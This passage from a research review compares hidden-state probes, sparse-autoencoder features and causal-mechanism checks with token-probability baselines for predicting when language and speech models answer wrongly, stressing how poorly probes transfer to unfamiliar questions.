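| Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probes had a higher AUROC every time, though with Llama the lead was small on every dataset except Winobias. Winobias has some sentences that fit gender stereotypes and others that go against them. A probe might do well there just by recognising the second kind, if the model tends to get those wrong.

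Probes also had difficulty identifying repeated errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns among them. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes may therefore miss some of the errors that sampling misses, at least when those errors are factual.

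Some of the signal that a probe finds in hidden states is already in the token probabilities. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied each of six models' output layers to that model's intermediate states and calculated the entropy and the probability of the generated token at each layer. A classifier trained on these features predicted correctness on TriviaQA with AUROCs of 0.747 to 0.847. The most important features were the final layer's entropy and log-probability, which are ordinary output scores, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the final one. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the confidence that the models stated when asked, but not with raw token probability, so the gain over token probability is unknown.

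The headline accuracy of about 75% should also be compared with a baseline. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a classifier trained on hidden states predicted whether the model's answer was correct with 75.9% accuracy, while always predicting that it was correct would have been 69.9% accurate.

A probe may also be detecting hard questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a 2026 paper, reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, before a model wrote any code, whether its first attempt at a programming task would pass. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The comparison doesn't include token probability, which isn't available before the first token.

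*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. In responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the mean and minimum token log-probabilities and 0.641 for a classifier that saw only the words. On a second set of questions, designed to test the effect of difficulty, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But the hidden states could help distinguish between two answers to the same question, where sequence likelihood is weak.

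Hidden-state probes can do worse than simple baselines. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes meant to find where a model's reasoning went wrong scored below a rule based on length in all 20 runs, even though about two thirds of the test cases for one probe had been in its training data.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar questions

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine token probability with measurements of how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. They focus on the feed-forward blocks, which seem to store much of a transformer's factual knowledge. They measure how much these blocks contribute to the state, how far the state turns between steps, and how close it is to the average states for right and wrong answers. A trained classifier turns these measurements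 and the token's probability into a new confidence score.

Averaged over three models and six datasets, the new score had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for perplexity. Xu, Chen and colleagues gave perplexity the same kind of training, but its performance usually stayed the same or got worse. The gain therefore seems to come from the hidden states and not merely from the labelled examples.

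They use the score to decide which questions to answer, with a guarantee on accuracy. Suppose the model gets c of n calibration questions right. The threshold lets it answer a share 1 − α of all questions, and at least a share 1 − β of its right answers pass. Then:

P(right | answered) ≥ [(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))] × (c / n)

If the model gets half of 1,000 calibration questions right, answers 60% of all questions, and keeps 90% of its right answers, at least about 75% of the answers it gives should be right.

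The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. In this example, about 30% of wrong answers also pass the threshold. Suppose the model gets only 20% of some unfamiliar questions right, and the same shares of right and wrong answers pass. Only 43% of the answers that pass will then be right, even though the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

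Xu, Chen and colleagues call the hidden states of right answers "in-distribution" and those of wrong answers "out-of-distribution". Their training and test questions come from the same datasets, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar questions.

### Sparse features in Whisper

A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that single features will be easier to interpret. In a speech model, one feature might respond to traffic and another to laughter. For Whisper large-v3, Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that turns the 1,280 numbers in a hidden state into 10,240 features, only 50 of which are active at a time. They averaged the features over each clip and trained a linear classifier to predict which non-speech clips Whisper's default rule would accept as speech.

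Averaged over all layers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 on a mixture of test sounds, compared with 0.77 for one trained on the original hidden states. For the small model, the classifier scored 0.74 and the one trained on the original hidden states scored 0.76. Between 50 and 100 features were enough for nearly all of the performance.

These results can't show that hidden states reveal more than output probabilities do, because the labels came from Whisper's default rule, and the two output scores used in that rule predict the labels perfectly by definition. The classifier does show that the encoder, which processes the audio before Whisper writes anything, already contains some information about those scores.

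Classifiers trained on these features from one collection of sounds did worse on another. For large-v3, a classifier trained on WHAM!, a collection of background noise, had an AUROC of 0.73 on other WHAM! recordings but 0.59 on the more varied FSD50k. A classifier trained on FSD50k had an AUROC of 0.76 on FSD50k and 0.62 on WHAM!. Training on a mixture of collections gave an AUROC of at least 0.72 on each of them.

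Aparin and colleagues also changed the features while Whisper was running, pushing the most informative ones away from values associated with hallucination. In the small model, changing 25 features in the last encoder layer cut the share of clips accepted as speech from 72.6% to 14.1%. The word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 3.50% to 4.45%, but the character error rate on two Chinese collections rose from 22.0% to 79.0% and from 27.0% to 93.0%. They suggest that the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech, which would mean that the repair fails on unfamiliar inputs too.

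### Moving a probe to new questions

Orgad and colleagues tested the objection to probes most directly. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. On these new kinds of question, the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than a token score that needed no training or labels. Most of the probes' AUROCs were still above 0.5, which on its own would seem to suggest a general internal sign of error.

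Their scoring also favored the probes. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a signal can be reversed in another dataset, but a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse it. Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

One explanation is that models represent errors differently in different tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that linear probes trained on different tasks had little in common. When they forced the probes to use only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had also reported that probes generalized poorly from one task to another, and suggested that training on many tasks at once might help. Azizian and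 colleagues tried mixtures of tasks and probes, but these didn't solve the problem.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler probe. It took the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. The directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to each other in two of three small models. An answer can then score high along one direction but not another, so a direction learned on one task is little help in judging answers on the next.

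Armstrong and colleagues' probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. That baseline may have been unusually weak because they scored ready-made answers placed after a bare question, a condition in which Kim and Kang's token scores did much worse. Armstrong and colleagues' paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may no longer hold the stronger conclusion.

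More elaborate probes have had similar trouble. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable elements to the prompt and usually improves on a linear probe when the training and test questions come from the same datasets. When trained on two datasets and tested on a third, both methods did poorly, and the only clear gain came when the third was TriviaQA. Detectors transfer even less well between models. In a pilot test in *CHORD* (2026), three kinds of trained detector performed almost at random when moved between models of similar size. A developer who replaces a model would therefore have to collect labelled errors again.

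### Checking whether a model still uses the same method

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the transfer problem by using only the parts of the hidden state that cause the model's answers. They identify how the model solves a task on familiar inputs, then check whether it handles a new input the same way.

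In one task, the model reads that William and Elizabeth were working at a school and that William decided to give a computer to someone, and it must name Elizabeth. Earlier research had found that models work out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copy the name from that position. Huang and colleagues located the directions in the hidden state that hold this position. To test a new sentence, they transplant that part of its hidden state into a run on a familiar sentence:

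r_new = r_familiar − P r_familiar + P r_test

Here r is the hidden state at the chosen place, and P keeps only the directions that encode the position. If the unrepeated name came second in the new sentence, the model should now give the second name from the familiar sentence. The confidence score is the share of expected results when this test is repeated with several familiar sentences. A low score suggests that the model has stopped solving the task in its usual way.

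They tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks, each with two changes that left the task the same but lowered accuracy. The changes included using names of Chinese poets, giving prices in lira and adding typing errors. The table gives AUROCs on familiar inputs, then their average for the two changed versions. The token score is the length-normalised likelihood of the first tokens of the response, and the ordinary probe reads the end of the prompt.

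| Task | Token score | Ordinary probe | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| Which name is not repeated? | 0.94 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 1.00 → 0.91 |
| Which country is a city in? | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| MMLU exam questions | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Withholding answers about Harry Potter | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
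| Average | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.90 → 0.86 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe was clearly better than the token score. After the changes, it had no advantage on average, and the token score beat it in six of the ten versions. The mechanism check's performance fell much less, but it wasn't always the best method. On longer Harry Potter passages, it reached 0.860, while a token score that used only the answer tokens reached 0.931.

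A further test varied the size of the change. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the AUROC was 0.903 for the token score and 0.932 for the mechanism check. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the token score's AUROC fell to 0.693, but the mechanism check's AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.931. Token probability was therefore less useful when the model made more errors.

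Huang and colleagues count an input as unfamiliar if it differs from the examples used to find the mechanism, even if similar inputs appeared in the model's training data. Llama's training data surely included prices in lira, for example. Their results are therefore strong evidence about changes in wording and format, but weaker evidence about new knowledge.

The method also requires knowing how the model solves the task. On MMLU, where the subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, the method had no advantage on familiar questions and only a small one on changed ones. Each check takes several extra runs of the model. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on text, and to use it on a speech model, a researcher would first have to find out how that model gets from the sound to the answer.
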